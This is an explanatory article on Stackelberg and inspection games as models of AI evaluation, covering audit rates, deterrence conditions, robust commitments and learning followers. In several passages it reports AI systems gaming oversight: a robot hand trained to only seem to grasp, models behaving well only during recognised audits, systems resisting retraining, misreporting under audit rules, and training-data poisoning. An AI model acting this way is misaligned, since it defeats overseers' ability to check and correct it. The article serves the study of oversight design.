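# Stackelberg games between developers and evaluators: which safety mechanisms stay stable as AI capability grows

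## What is a Stackelberg game, and who moves first when AI is evaluated?

A Stackelberg game is a model from game theory in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and another player, the follower, sees that commitment before choosing. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the model in 1934 for a market with two sellers. The firm that sets its output first can earn more than it would if both chose at once, because its rival must adjust to output that is already fixed.

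Researchers now apply the same structure to AI safety. In one case, an evaluator (the body or team that tests or audits an AI system or the company behind it) sets out how it will inspect, and the company (the developer) decides how to train and release its systems with that in mind. In the other, an overseer (whoever sets and enforces the rules an AI system acts under) decides what the system may do, and the system then acts. In both cases, the first mover's rules have to work after the other side has adapted to them.

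### Commitment, best response and equilibrium

Write $x$ for the leader's strategy, $y$ for the follower's, and $u_L$ and $u_F$ for their payoffs. The follower's best response to $x$ is the choice that gives it the highest payoff against $x$. Several choices may tie, so $BR(x)$ stands for the whole set of them. The leader's problem is then

$$x^* \in \arg\max_{x}\ \max_{y \in BR(x)} u_L(x,y), \qquad BR(x) = \arg\max_{y}\, u_F(x,y).$$

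In the formula, the leader works out how the follower would respond to each possible strategy, then commits to the one that earns the leader the most given that response. That strategy and the follower's response to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium. The strategy can be an entire rule, usually called a mechanism, such as an audit rate, a test, a permission limit or a reward schedule.

Commitment is a demanding word here. It means a strategy that the leader must carry out even when it would later prefer not to. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, names two requirements: the leader cannot backtrack, and the follower sees the commitment before moving. (Whether a real developer believes an evaluator's threat, and whether the evaluator carries it out, is a separate problem.)

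In the more familiar Nash equilibrium, neither side commits. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines both concepts. A pair $(x^*, y^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone, so that $u_L(x^*,y^*) \ge u_L(x,y^*)$ for every $x$, and likewise for the other player. Each player takes the other's strategy as given, whereas a Stackelberg leader considers both how a change in its strategy directly affects its own payoff and how the follower's changed response affects that payoff.

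### What commitment is worth in a small game

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm used the following game in their 2006 paper on computing the best strategy to commit to. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Suppose first that both players choose at the same time. The row player gets more from Top than from Bottom whether the column player picks Left (2 instead of 1) or Right (4 instead of 3), so the row player picks Top. The column player can work this out and picks Left, which gives a payoff of 1 instead of 0. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and the row player gets 2.

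Suppose the row player moves first and commits to Bottom. The column player then gets 0 from Left and 1 from Right, so it picks Right and the row player earns 3. Bottom is worse than Top for the row player in every column, but committing to it helps because it changes which column the other player picks. Announcing Bottom without committing to it would fail. Conitzer points out, for a version of this game with the row player's payoffs one unit lower, that a row player who only states an intention to play Bottom can still gain one unit by switching back to Top. The column player expects the switch, so it stays with Left.

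The row player can do better still by committing to a mixture. If it plays Top with probability $p$, the column player earns $p$ from Left and $1-p$ from Right, so it prefers Right whenever $p$ is below one half. The row player earns $4p + 3(1-p) = 3 + p$ against Right, but only $2p + (1-p) = 1 + p$ against Left. Both expressions rise with $p$, so the row player wants to play Top as often as it can without making the column player switch to Left. The limit is $p = 1/2$, where the row player earns 3.5. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through the same numbers and puts the value of commitment at 1.5, or 75 per cent of what the row player earns without it.

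Mixing helps because the row player plays Bottom only to make Right attractive to the column player, and playing it with probability one half is enough for that. The row player can play Top with the remaining probability, and earns one more unit whenever it does than Bottom would give.

The column player must know the probabilities the row player is using, but not which action was drawn. If the row player tossed a coin and visibly committed to the resulting action, the column player would answer Top with Left and Bottom with Right. The row player would then average 2.5, which is worse than committing to Bottom outright. Similarly, an auditor can publish that it will open one file in ten, but it must not reveal which files.

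At exactly $p = 1/2$ the column player is indifferent, so we need a rule for breaking ties. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium, used in the formula above, breaks them in the leader's favour and gives 3.5. The weak version breaks them against the leader, replacing the inner maximum with a minimum, so the row player would earn only 1.5 at an even mix. It could still earn 3.49 by committing to Top with probability 0.49, or 3.499 with probability 0.499, approaching 3.5 without reaching it. The strong convention is usually defended on the grounds that the leader can secure the favourable response by giving up very little. Even so, a leader that commits close to $p = 1/2$ and slightly misjudges the follower can lose about two units.

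In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) found that in finite games where players may mix, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as its payoffs in Nash equilibrium or in correlated equilibrium, where a shared signal coordinates the players. This result depends on the freedom to mix. A guard who can cover only one of two doors, and must show an intruder which one, would be better off not leading. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, Conitzer notes that the best mixed commitment coincides with the Nash strategy, so leading brings no advantage. Evaluators and developers are rarely in pure conflict, because both lose from a disaster and both pay for a pointless audit, so commitment can still benefit the leader.

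Commitment also has a computational benefit. To find the best mixed commitment, one calculates the leader's highest possible payoff for each of the follower's actions, assuming that action remains a best response, and picks the largest. In the example, these payoffs are 2 for Left and 3.5 for Right. Each calculation is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, whereas no efficient method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game.

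### Who leads whom

Three pairings recur in the literature on AI.

| Leader | Follower | What the leader commits to | What fixes the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Developer | Audit rates, tests, passing scores | A standard published before the developer trains or submits a system |
| Overseer | AI system | Permissions, rewards, monitoring rules | A rule or scoring model that stays frozen while the system learns or acts |
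| Developer | Users and attackers | Who gets a model, and when | A release decision that comes before anyone can use the model |

The case of evaluator and developer borrows most from earlier practice. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) starts from Stackelberg security games, in which a defender divides scarce resources among targets and an attacker observes the (usually randomised) pattern before picking one. The US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have all scheduled patrols this way, saving the US government over $100 million. For AI, the targets are areas such as coding, medicine and law, the scarce resource is reviewers, and the followers are people and institutions with their own incentives. Patrols are easier to model, though, because the targets are known in advance, as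 with an airport's terminals. For AI, Kim and colleagues list estimating the payoffs and representing failures that arise only when tasks combine as unsolved problems.

Their example of poisoned training data also shows what "first" means. A dishonest annotator corrupts the data before any auditor looks at it, but the auditor is still the leader because it fixed its inspection policy in advance and the annotator chose what to corrupt knowing that policy.

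Followers seldom see the leader's whole policy. Kim and colleagues defend the assumption that they do as conservative, because a policy that survives partial leakage will probably survive milder conditions. This is right in a zero-sum game, where the leader's best commitment guarantees the same payoff whatever the follower knows. In other games it can fail. If the column player in the game above never learns of the even mix and expects Top, it plays Left, and the row player earns 1.5, less than the 2 it would have earned without a commitment. An evaluator's rule can deter a developer only if the developer knows about it, so when an evaluator relies on deterrence, publishing the rule is part of the mechanism.

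When an overseer leads and an AI system follows, the leader's strategy tends to be more complex. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), the designer first commits to a schedule of rewards without knowing the AI system's preferences or abilities. The system then sends a report about itself, which may be its performance on an evaluation. After the mechanism replies, the system receives private information about the situation and acts. The rewards can be graded, as in training, or all-or-nothing, as when a user decides which parts of a computer an AI agent may access. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler commitment, in which a company runs a fixed number of tests on a coding assistant and deploys it only if none of them detects deliberately insecure code.

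Freezing a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can hold such a commitment in place. Garrido-Merchán lists frozen weights and an unchangeable reward model, the network that scores a system's outputs during training, as machine learning's counterparts of a credible promise. While the reward model stays fixed and training pushes the system towards higher scores, whoever chose the reward model leads. If the reward model and the system update at the same pace, the game is simultaneous and has a different solution. Cai and colleagues classify much adversarial safety training as simultaneous play, in which an attacking model and a defending model improve against each other in the same round.

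An AI system's behaviour follows from its code, so an overseer with a copy may be able to run it and see what it will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) starts from this possibility. If the system's weights are frozen, the overseer can then respond to it, which puts the system in something like the leader's position. This differs from ordinary leadership because, as *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) describes it, the simulating player gives up some payoff to make the other player commit, and the other player does not know whether anyone is observing it. Randomness that a simulation cannot reproduce makes the prediction less reliable.

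How often each side adapts can also reverse the order. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers that people adapt to, such as spam filters. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers write their emails to get past it, and the filter's operator leads. If the operator retrains every few hours while spammers change tactics once a week, the spammers have to plan for the filter's reaction, and they lead. Zrnic and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions on how both sides learn, play settles at the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. In one standard model, logistic regression, both sides prefer the outcome in which the adapting people lead. By the same reasoning, an evaluator that revises its standard once a year leads a developer that retrains every month, while a monitor that its operators update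 daily follows a model whose weights have not changed for months.

A developer that moves after its evaluator can still move before the people who use its models. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model an AI laboratory whose new model helps both software defenders and attackers. The laboratory first commits to a release schedule, which determines how capable each side is at each moment. The defender must then find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker needs only a working exploit and may extract one from the patch itself. Each attempted step succeeds with a probability that depends on the model the player has. The defender's expected losses under each schedule are calculated by working backwards from the last round, and the laboratory weighs these losses against the drawbacks of delaying release.

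In this game, early access to the model helps the defender, and in the calibrated version it is also the laboratory's best choice. Releasing the model to both sides at once does not help the defender and can hurt it. The calibration uses capability estimates from a panel of language models, so the ranking of release schedules is more reliable than the exact length of the head start. Mozilla had this kind of early access in practice when it used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release.

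### What an AI system's payoff means

A model that treats an AI system as the follower gives it a payoff function. This requires only that the system's choices be coherent and stable, not that it want anything. An observer can then describe the choices as if the system were maximising some quantity, and that quantity is its payoff. Bergemann and colleagues trace this reading to revealed preference in economics, where "preferences" are shorthand for consistent choices. They also consider a more literal reading, in which an AI system's preferences are the rewards it received in training. Training combines several objectives in complicated ways, however, and the result is often opaque. The designer in their model is therefore unsure what the system's payoff is and has to plan across the possibilities.

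Kovařík and colleagues also set aside consciousness, desires and true understanding, because their argument only needs a system to behave as if it reasoned strategically. They give the example of some weeds that have evolved to look like the crop they grow among, because farmers pull out the ones that look different. The weeds don't plan this, but a model in which they "choose" their appearance to avoid removal predicts the result. Training can select behaviour in a similar way. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand trained on human approval learned to position itself so that it only seemed to grasp an object.

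The as-if reading works only if a system's choices are fairly consistent. If they flip with small changes of wording, the system has no stable payoff, and a best response calculated for it will predict its behavior poorly. Bergemann and colleagues expect commercial pressure to make AI systems more coherent, which is plausible but still a forecast. They add that the payoff usually depends on instructions, so a model asked to make a million dollars may need a different payoff function from the same model asked to do something else.

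*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that training raises a difficulty most economic models never face. A developer can retrain an AI system in response to what it did, whereas an employer cannot rewrite an employee's preferences. The leader therefore partly controls the follower's payoff, and a system that can tell it is in training may act to avoid being changed.

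## What does it mean for a safety mechanism to stay stable as capability grows?

The games so far had fixed actions and fixed payoffs. A more capable follower may have more actions, better information or more to gain, so whether a mechanism survives rising capability is a question about a family of games, one for each capability level. Write $\kappa$ for the capability parameter, the quantity in a model that stands for how capable the follower is. At each level, divide the follower's actions into a safe set $S$ and an unsafe set $U$. The safety margin of a mechanism $x$ is the follower's payoff from its best safe action minus its payoff from its best unsafe one:

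$$m(x,\kappa) = \max_{y \in S(\kappa)} u_F(x,y;\kappa)\; -\; \max_{y \in U(\kappa)} u_F(x,y;\kappa).$$

While the margin is positive, the follower's best response is safe. The mechanism's critical capability is the value of $\kappa$ at which the margin reaches zero.

### Three claims about stability

"This mechanism is stable" can mean any of the following:

- A fixed mechanism still makes the safe action a best response, so $m(x,\kappa) \ge 0$ for the same $x$ throughout the range.
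- The leader can keep its own payoff above some floor by redesigning the mechanism as $\kappa$ rises.
- The safety margin stays above a set size, so $m(x,\kappa) \ge \mu$ for some $\mu > 0$.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. A company pays 3 for every bug fix that passes review to a contractor who works with AI agents. A real fix costs the contractor 1, leaving a profit of 2. A fake fix, which makes the tests pass but leaves the bug in place, costs 0.5 and earns the 3 only if the review misses it. With detection rate $d$ (the probability that an inspection reveals a violation that is there), the average profit from a fake is $3(1-d) - 0.5$. Subtracting this from the profit on a real fix gives a safety margin of $3d - 0.5$. Suppose the contractor gets better at hiding fakes, which lowers the detection rate to $d = 1/(1+\kappa)$.

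If the company insists on a margin of at least 0.5, the contract meets that requirement up to $\kappa = 2$. It still makes real fixes the better choice until $\kappa = 5$, its critical capability. After that the company can raise the pay, which helps because the contractor then loses more when the review exposes a fake. At pay $r$ the margin is $rd - 0.5$. If a real fix is worth 5 to the company and the review costs 0.2, the company earns $4.8 - r$. A company that wants to earn at least 1 can pay up to 3.8, which keeps the contractor honest until $\kappa = 6.6$. The arrangement's capability limit is therefore 2 if the company requires the 0.5 margin, 5 if it only needs real fixes to be the better choice at the original pay, and 6.6 if it can also raise the pay.

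A margin above a fixed threshold guarantees that the safe action is a best response, but a payoff floor does not, because a leader can stay above its floor while tolerating violations that barely reduce its payoff. The leader can also meet a low enough floor by switching the system off.

A mechanism may also fail while capability is moving from one level to another. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) studies relationships that leave both humans and AI better off than they would be without each other. Such a relationship persists on a path of increasing capability if both sides are better off at every point on the path. The same definition works for mechanisms, which must then hold at every point, including those between the start and the end. Suppose the review catches half of all fakes, and the contractor learns to fake fixes while a real fix still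 costs 4. Faking then earns 1, doing nothing earns 0 and fixing loses 1, so the contractor fakes. When it later learns to fix bugs cheaply, a real fix earns 2, and it stops faking. An evaluator who checked only the start and the end of this path would find no violations.

A path can also change several quantities at once. In Mohseni's bargaining model, whether trade can keep humans better off depends less on the AI's output per unit of resources than on how far the AI can do without humans, what each side loses if bargaining fails, and who has more bargaining power. Mohseni explicitly assumes that these three factors shift in the AI's favour as capability grows. Anyone who claims that a mechanism fails "as capability grows" likewise needs to state which quantities change.

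### How capability enters the game

We can model growing capability as easier or more effective concealment, as we did with the contractor's skill at hiding fakes, or as better information. Suppose the company reviews a random half of all submissions, and a review always exposes a fake. A contractor that finds out which submissions the company will review can do the real work on those and fake the rest. The company still reviews half the work, but the detection rate falls from one half to zero. Bergemann and colleagues measure an AI system's capability by combining information with execution, the ability to carry out an action.

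Capability can also raise the gain from a violation. With a detection rate of one half, the original contract has a margin of 1. If a successful fake also gives the contractor a bonus worth 1.5 on top of its pay, that bonus is worth 0.75 on average, and the margin falls to 0.25. A bonus above 2 makes the margin negative, even though the detection rate hasn't changed. A more capable system may also choose its best response more precisely, which requires the separate model below.

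New actions are the least predictable channel. In a zero-sum game they can never help the leader. For any commitment, the follower picks the response that is worst for the leader, and a longer list of responses can only lower that minimum or leave it where it was. If $Y \subseteq Y'$, then

$$\max_x \min_{y \in Y'} u_L(x,y) \;\le\; \max_x \min_{y \in Y} u_L(x,y).$$

In other games the follower adopts a new action when it pays the follower, and this may be good or bad for the leader. Take the contractor again, with pay fixed at 3 and no review:

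| Contractor's action | Contractor's payoff | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the bug | 0 | 0 |
| Fix it slowly | −1 | 2 |
| Fix it quickly | 2 | 2 |
| Fake the fix | 2.5 | −3 |

When the contractor can only leave the bug or fix it slowly, it leaves the bug and the company gets nothing. Adding a quick fix raises the company's payoff to 2, and adding a fake fix then lowers it to −3. The payoff also rises and then falls if the company can reset the pay each time. With only the slow fix available, the company does best by paying 4, which gives it a payoff of 1. Once the quick fix is available, it does best by paying 1, which gives it 4. When faking becomes possible, a review that catches half the fakes gives it 3.8. The review deters the contractor from ever faking, but it costs the company 0.2.

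### Why the best commitment is fragile

In the two-by-two game of the previous section, the leader's best commitment was an even mix of Top and Bottom, which gave it a payoff of 3.5 because the follower responded with Right. If Right is the safe action, the safety margin at this mix is zero, because Left and Right both give the follower 0.5. Zero margins are common because a larger margin usually lowers the leader's payoff. A leader that maximises its payoff therefore leaves no margin, and its mechanism is already at its critical capability when adopted.

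Suppose the follower's payoff from Right against Top falls from 0 to −0.05. Against the even mix, Right now gives the follower 0.475 and Left still gives 0.5, so the follower switches to Left. The leader's payoff drops by 2, to 1.5, because one of the follower's payoffs changed by 0.05. If the leader plays Top 45 per cent of the time instead, Right gives the follower 0.5275 and Left gives 0.45, so the follower goes back to Right and the leader gets 3.45. A leader that knew the new payoffs exactly could get about 3.49, so protecting against the error lowers the leader's payoff by only about 0.04.

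*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives a general bound on how much the leader loses by allowing for follower errors. The leader assumes that the follower may pick any action whose payoff is within $\delta$ of the best, and that it will pick the one that hurts the leader most. It does not matter whether the leader misjudged the follower's payoffs or the follower misread the commitment or failed to find its best response. The bound depends on the inducibility gap $\Delta$, the largest number such that, for every follower action, some commitment makes that action better for the follower than all the others by at least $\Delta$. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the leader's loss from tolerating errors up to $\delta$ is at most $\delta/\Delta$, provided $\delta$ is smaller than $\Delta$.

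Their proof also gives a construction, which puts weight $\delta/\Delta$ on the commitment that most strongly favours the desired response and the remaining weight on the optimal commitment. In the two-by-two game $\Delta$ is 1, because pure Bottom makes Right better by 1 and pure Top makes Left better by 1. For $\delta = 0.1$, the construction puts weight 0.9 on the even mix and 0.1 on pure Bottom, so the leader plays Top 45 per cent of the time.

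Once $\delta$ reaches $\Delta$, the leader's payoff can drop suddenly. Finding the best robust commitment is also NP-hard, and no known method does it efficiently in large games. The gap $\Delta$ depends on the game, so it changes with capability. If a violation becomes worth more than any commitment can offset, no commitment gives the leader a margin.

The problem is worse with several followers. When a single follower faces a tie, it loses nothing by doing what the leader prefers. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) studies a leader whose followers play a game among themselves, as developers competing under one standard would. That game may have many equilibria, and the leader's favorite may be bad for all the followers. A small change in the leader's strategy can also sharply change the set of equilibria. The paper therefore has the leader plan for the worst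 outcome among all near-equilibria, which is safer than assuming that the followers will reach the equilibrium the leader prefers.

### Followers that do not calculate best responses

One objection is that AI systems do not compute best responses. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing agent. A regulation required certified suppliers, whose prices were nearly twice those of the others. When the instructions stated the requirement and no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 per cent for Gemma 4 31B, while five models stayed at 100. A follower that cared only about money would not respond this way, because even a small fine makes violation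 slightly less attractive than no fine. Naming the fine seems to have led some models to treat violation as something the company could pay for rather than something forbidden. So a leader cannot assume that its mechanism leaves the follower's payoffs unchanged, because the wording may alter them.

Models respond to incentives they can see. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five commercial models to report how much each part of an input had influenced their answer. Understating an influence lowered the chance of a check under one audit rule and had no effect on it under another. When the prompt stated the payoffs, the models switched almost completely between understating and telling the truth as the rule changed.

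The standard way to model an imperfect follower is the logit, or quantal response, model. The follower chooses better actions more often, but not always. With one safe and one unsafe action, the probability of a violation depends only on the safety margin $m$ and a precision $\lambda$:

$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\lambda m}}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the follower chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows its choice approaches an exact best response. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) cites behavioural estimates of $\lambda$ from 4 to 16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1.

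| Precision $\lambda$ | Violation rate if violating gains 0.1 | Violation rate if violating loses 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 4 | 60% | 40% |
| 16 | 83% | 17% |
| 50 | 99% | under 1% |

When a system chooses with low precision, an evaluator will have trouble telling a mechanism with a positive margin from one without. As the system gets better at choosing, the first mechanism grows stronger and the second breaks, so the evaluator learns which is which only after the system improves. The objection therefore affects how fast a mechanism fails more than which mechanisms fail.

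Precision also determines how much margin the leader needs. With a single unsafe action, keeping violations at 1 per cent requires $\lambda m$ to be about 4.6, which means a margin of 0.29 at a precision of 16 but only 0.09 at 50. With $n$ equally attractive unsafe actions, the violation rate becomes $n/(n + e^{\lambda m})$. At a precision of 50 and a margin of 0.1, increasing the number of unsafe actions from one to a hundred raises the violation rate from under 1 per cent to 40 per cent. A system that becomes more precise while discovering new ways to cheat may therefore become either safer or less safe.

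The relevant margin is in the system's own payoffs. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models capability as "optimizing power". In one of its examples, which has the logit form, an AI system sets two railway switches. Humans value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. The system values the first three settings as humans do, but it values the crash at 1. If the system starts with equal chances for all four, the probability of a crash rises from 25 per cent at zero power to 31 per cent at a power of 1, 70 per cent at 10 and over 99 per cent at 50.

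Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) fitted precision to seven language models in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* and concluded that it is not a fixed trait. The fitted value depends on the payoffs and also reflects the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In a bluffing game, each model's earlier bluffing rate predicted its later choices at least as well as any logit equilibrium they tried. Rewording the game left Claude Haiku's bluffing rate near 59 per cent but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 8 per cent to about 65 per cent.

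Some evidence, from models that are now old, suggests that larger and better-reasoning models play games more precisely. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that scores in games rose with model size, and in *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025) the models trained to reason at length, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did best. The logit model is a good guide to which way rising precision pushes a mechanism, but it predicts the violation rate of a particular system poorly.

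### Followers that learn

A follower may also reach its response by trial and error. Theorists measure such learners by regret, which is how much better the follower could have done in hindsight by always playing one fixed action. Swap regret is a stricter measure of how much the follower could have gained by replacing one of its actions with another every time it used that action. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proved that if a follower's average swap regret vanishes, the leader's average payoff cannot stay above its Stackelberg value, the payoff it would get from its best commitment against an exact best response. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) showed that for any learner without low swap regret, there is a game in which a leader can earn more than that value by varying its strategy over time.

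A leader may therefore do well only because its follower learns badly, and it should expect to lose that surplus as the follower improves. The surplus can be large even when the follower is nearly perfect. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a game with a Stackelberg value of zero in which the leader earns $r/\epsilon$ against a follower with average regret $r$, for $r$ up to $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the leader earns 0.1 per round against a follower with an average regret of 0.001.

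A leader playing against a single no-regret learner can always secure at least its Stackelberg value. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) found that this guarantee can fail with two learners, even if both have vanishing regret.

It can fail with one follower too, if the leader is also learning. Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games*, proved this with a pair of games that differ in one entry. The leader picks a row, the follower sees it and picks a column, and each observes only its own noisy rewards. The leader's payoff comes first:

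| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.6, $\delta$ | 0.2, (0 or $2\delta$) |
| **B** | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If the uncertain entry is 0, the follower answers A with C, so the leader should play A and earn 0.6. If it is $2\delta$, the follower answers A with D, so the leader should play B, which gives the leader 0.5 and the follower 0.6. When $\delta$ is small enough, the players cannot reliably tell the two games apart in the time they have. Whatever they do, in at least one of the games one player falls short of its Stackelberg payoff by a constant amount per round. As in the perturbed two-by-two game, this happens because the follower's choice of response barely affects its own payoff but greatly affects the leader's.

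Donahue and colleagues respond with a lower target that allows for small errors by the other player. If the leader waits for the follower's behavior to settle before starting to learn, both players can reach this target, with an average shortfall that shrinks to zero over time. Both can fall short by a constant amount per round if the leader finishes experimenting first. An evaluator runs this risk when it tunes its rule to a developer's first reactions, since those reactions may be experiments that the developer will soon abandon.

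Followers that learn also respond differently to rare events than followers that calculate. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) trained a language model under random audits and varied their frequency while holding the expected penalty constant: a penalty of 50 with probability 2 per cent, 20 with 5 per cent, or 5 with 20 per cent. A follower that maximises its expected payoff would treat these alike, but frequent, mild audits worked better. The share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the trained model's answers rose by about 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency. By this measure, the rare, severe audits were barely better than none (67.2 per cent against 66.6), although they halved a separate index of reward capture.

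## How much auditing deters a violation, and when does it stop working?

Suppose an evaluator's standard requires a safety test that a developer would rather skip. Skipping it gains the developer $g$ if nobody finds out and costs it $L$ if an audit exposes the omission, while complying pays zero. The evaluator has committed to auditing a share $a$ of all submissions, and an audit reveals a violation with detection rate $d$. Exposure then has probability $ad$, and the violation pays on average

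$$(1-ad)\,g - ad\,L = g - ad\,(g+L).$$

Complying is a best response when this is zero or less, which gives the deterrence condition

$$ad \ge \frac{g}{g+L}.$$

With $g=1$ and $L=4$, the right-hand side is 0.2. An evaluator whose audits detect 80 per cent of violations has to audit a quarter of submissions. If the detection rate falls to 40 per cent, it has to audit half, and at 20 per cent it has to audit all of them. Below 20 per cent, no audit rate deters the violation, because the developer gains on average even if it expects an audit every time.

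If skill at hiding lowers the detection rate to $1/(1+\kappa)$, as it did for the contractor in the previous section, an evaluator that audits half of all submissions deters violations only up to a critical capability of $\kappa = 1.5$. Auditing every submission raises that limit to $\kappa = 4$, the most that auditing alone can achieve. Raising the penalty to $L = 9$ as well would move the limit to $\kappa = 9$, but a company cannot lose more than it has, and the gain from a violation, $g$, may also grow. At $g = 4$ and $L = 4$, auditing everything works only up to $\kappa = 1$. The detection rate also falls if a system recognises an audit and behaves well only while it lasts.

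The developer may also save effort by faking the test, and it keeps that saving even when an audit exposes the fake. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) includes effort costs in a model of an AI agent that must justify its proposals to an auditor. If faking saves $s$, the condition becomes $ad\,(g+L) \ge g + s$. The paper prints the two effort costs with their signs reversed, but this version follows from the paper's own payoffs. A saving of 0.5 raises the required chance of exposure from 20 to 30 per cent.

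Audits can also flag honest developers by mistake. If this happens with probability $f$ per audit, a compliant developer loses $afL$ on average, and the condition for deterrence becomes $a\,[d(g+L) - fL] \ge g$. If an evaluator audits everything but detects only 15 per cent of violations, a penalty of about $5.7g$ is enough to deter when there are no false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent raises that to $8.5g$, and if the audit flagged honest and dishonest developers equally often, no penalty would deter violations. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) warns of an "over-penalization trap" when audits are imperfect.

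### Repeated audits and limited capacity

Repeated audits can find a violation that an earlier audit missed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 data-protection controls and detects a fault in an inspected control with probability 0.8. One audit finds a given faulty control with probability 0.32, and three annual audits find it with probability 0.686. The book argues for raising the detection rate over hiring more auditors. However, the chance of finding a fault in one audit is the share of controls inspected multiplied by the detection rate, so inspecting 16 controls at a detection rate of 0.4 also gives 0.32. The book's argument therefore depends on automated checks being cheap.

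The figure of 0.686 also depends on each audit having an independent chance of success. If the auditor's method instead always finds four kinds of fault out of five and never finds the fifth, the probability after three years is 0.627 and can never exceed 0.8. This matters for AI because a model that has learned to hide something from one test will probably hide it from the same test next year.

An evaluator may run out of audit capacity before its audits stop detecting violations. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) describes conditions under which even an inspector's highest feasible audit rate is too low to stop a firm from violating. With a detection rate of 0.8 and the payoffs above, an evaluator with staff for 200 audits a year can deter violations among at most 800 submissions. If AI tools help developers produce 1,000 submissions, the audit rate drops from 25 to 20 per cent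 and violating becomes worthwhile for all of them.

The same dilution affects training data. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that about 250 poisoned examples can corrupt a model during pre-training, however large the dataset is. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 random examples and recognises poison on sight. The probability of finding at least one of the 250 is 22 per cent in a dataset of 10 million examples, but 2.5 per cent in a dataset of 100 million. If the deterrence threshold is 20 per cent, this amount of checking deters the attacker only in the smaller dataset, even though the poison is no better hidden in the larger one.

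### An auditor that has made no commitment

All of this assumes that the auditor keeps auditing even when it finds nothing. Game theorists have studied auditors that commit to this and auditors that don't since the early 1960s in inspection games, first for arms control and later for taxes, fares and pollution. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls an inspector a leader if it announces a strategy and commits to it. In *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016), an inspector has to spread a limited number of inspections over a longer period. The inspector randomises its schedule in the same way whether or not it commits, but if it does commit, the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain instead of violating some of the time.

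*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats two AI models as players in an inspection game without commitment. A solver answers a question, properly or improperly, and an auditor decides whether to check the answer. An improper answer gives the solver an extra payoff $\Omega$, for instance because training has rewarded persuasive guesses, but the solver loses $D$ if the auditor checks it. The auditor gains $R$ for catching an improper answer, loses $F$ for challenging a proper one, and loses $c$ for every check.

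If $\Omega$ lies between zero and $D$ and a catch is worth more than a check costs, neither side can settle on one action. Constant checking makes the solver answer properly, which makes checking a waste, which makes improper answers pay again. In the only equilibrium both sides randomise, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent:

$$P(\text{proper answer}) = \frac{R-c}{R+F}, \qquad P(\text{audit}) = \frac{\Omega}{D}.$$

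The solver's penalty affects only the audit rate, and the violation rate depends only on the auditor's payoffs. Let $\Omega = 1$, $D = 5$, $R = 1$, $c = 0.1$ and $F = 0$. The auditor checks 20 per cent of answers, and 10 per cent of answers are improper, because at that rate the expected reward from a check, $0.1 \times 1$, equals its cost of 0.1. If the penalty doubles to 10, checking 10 per cent of answers is enough to keep the solver indifferent, so the audit rate halves while the share of improper answers stays at 10 per cent. Uncaught improper answers therefore rise from 8 to 9 per cent of all answers.

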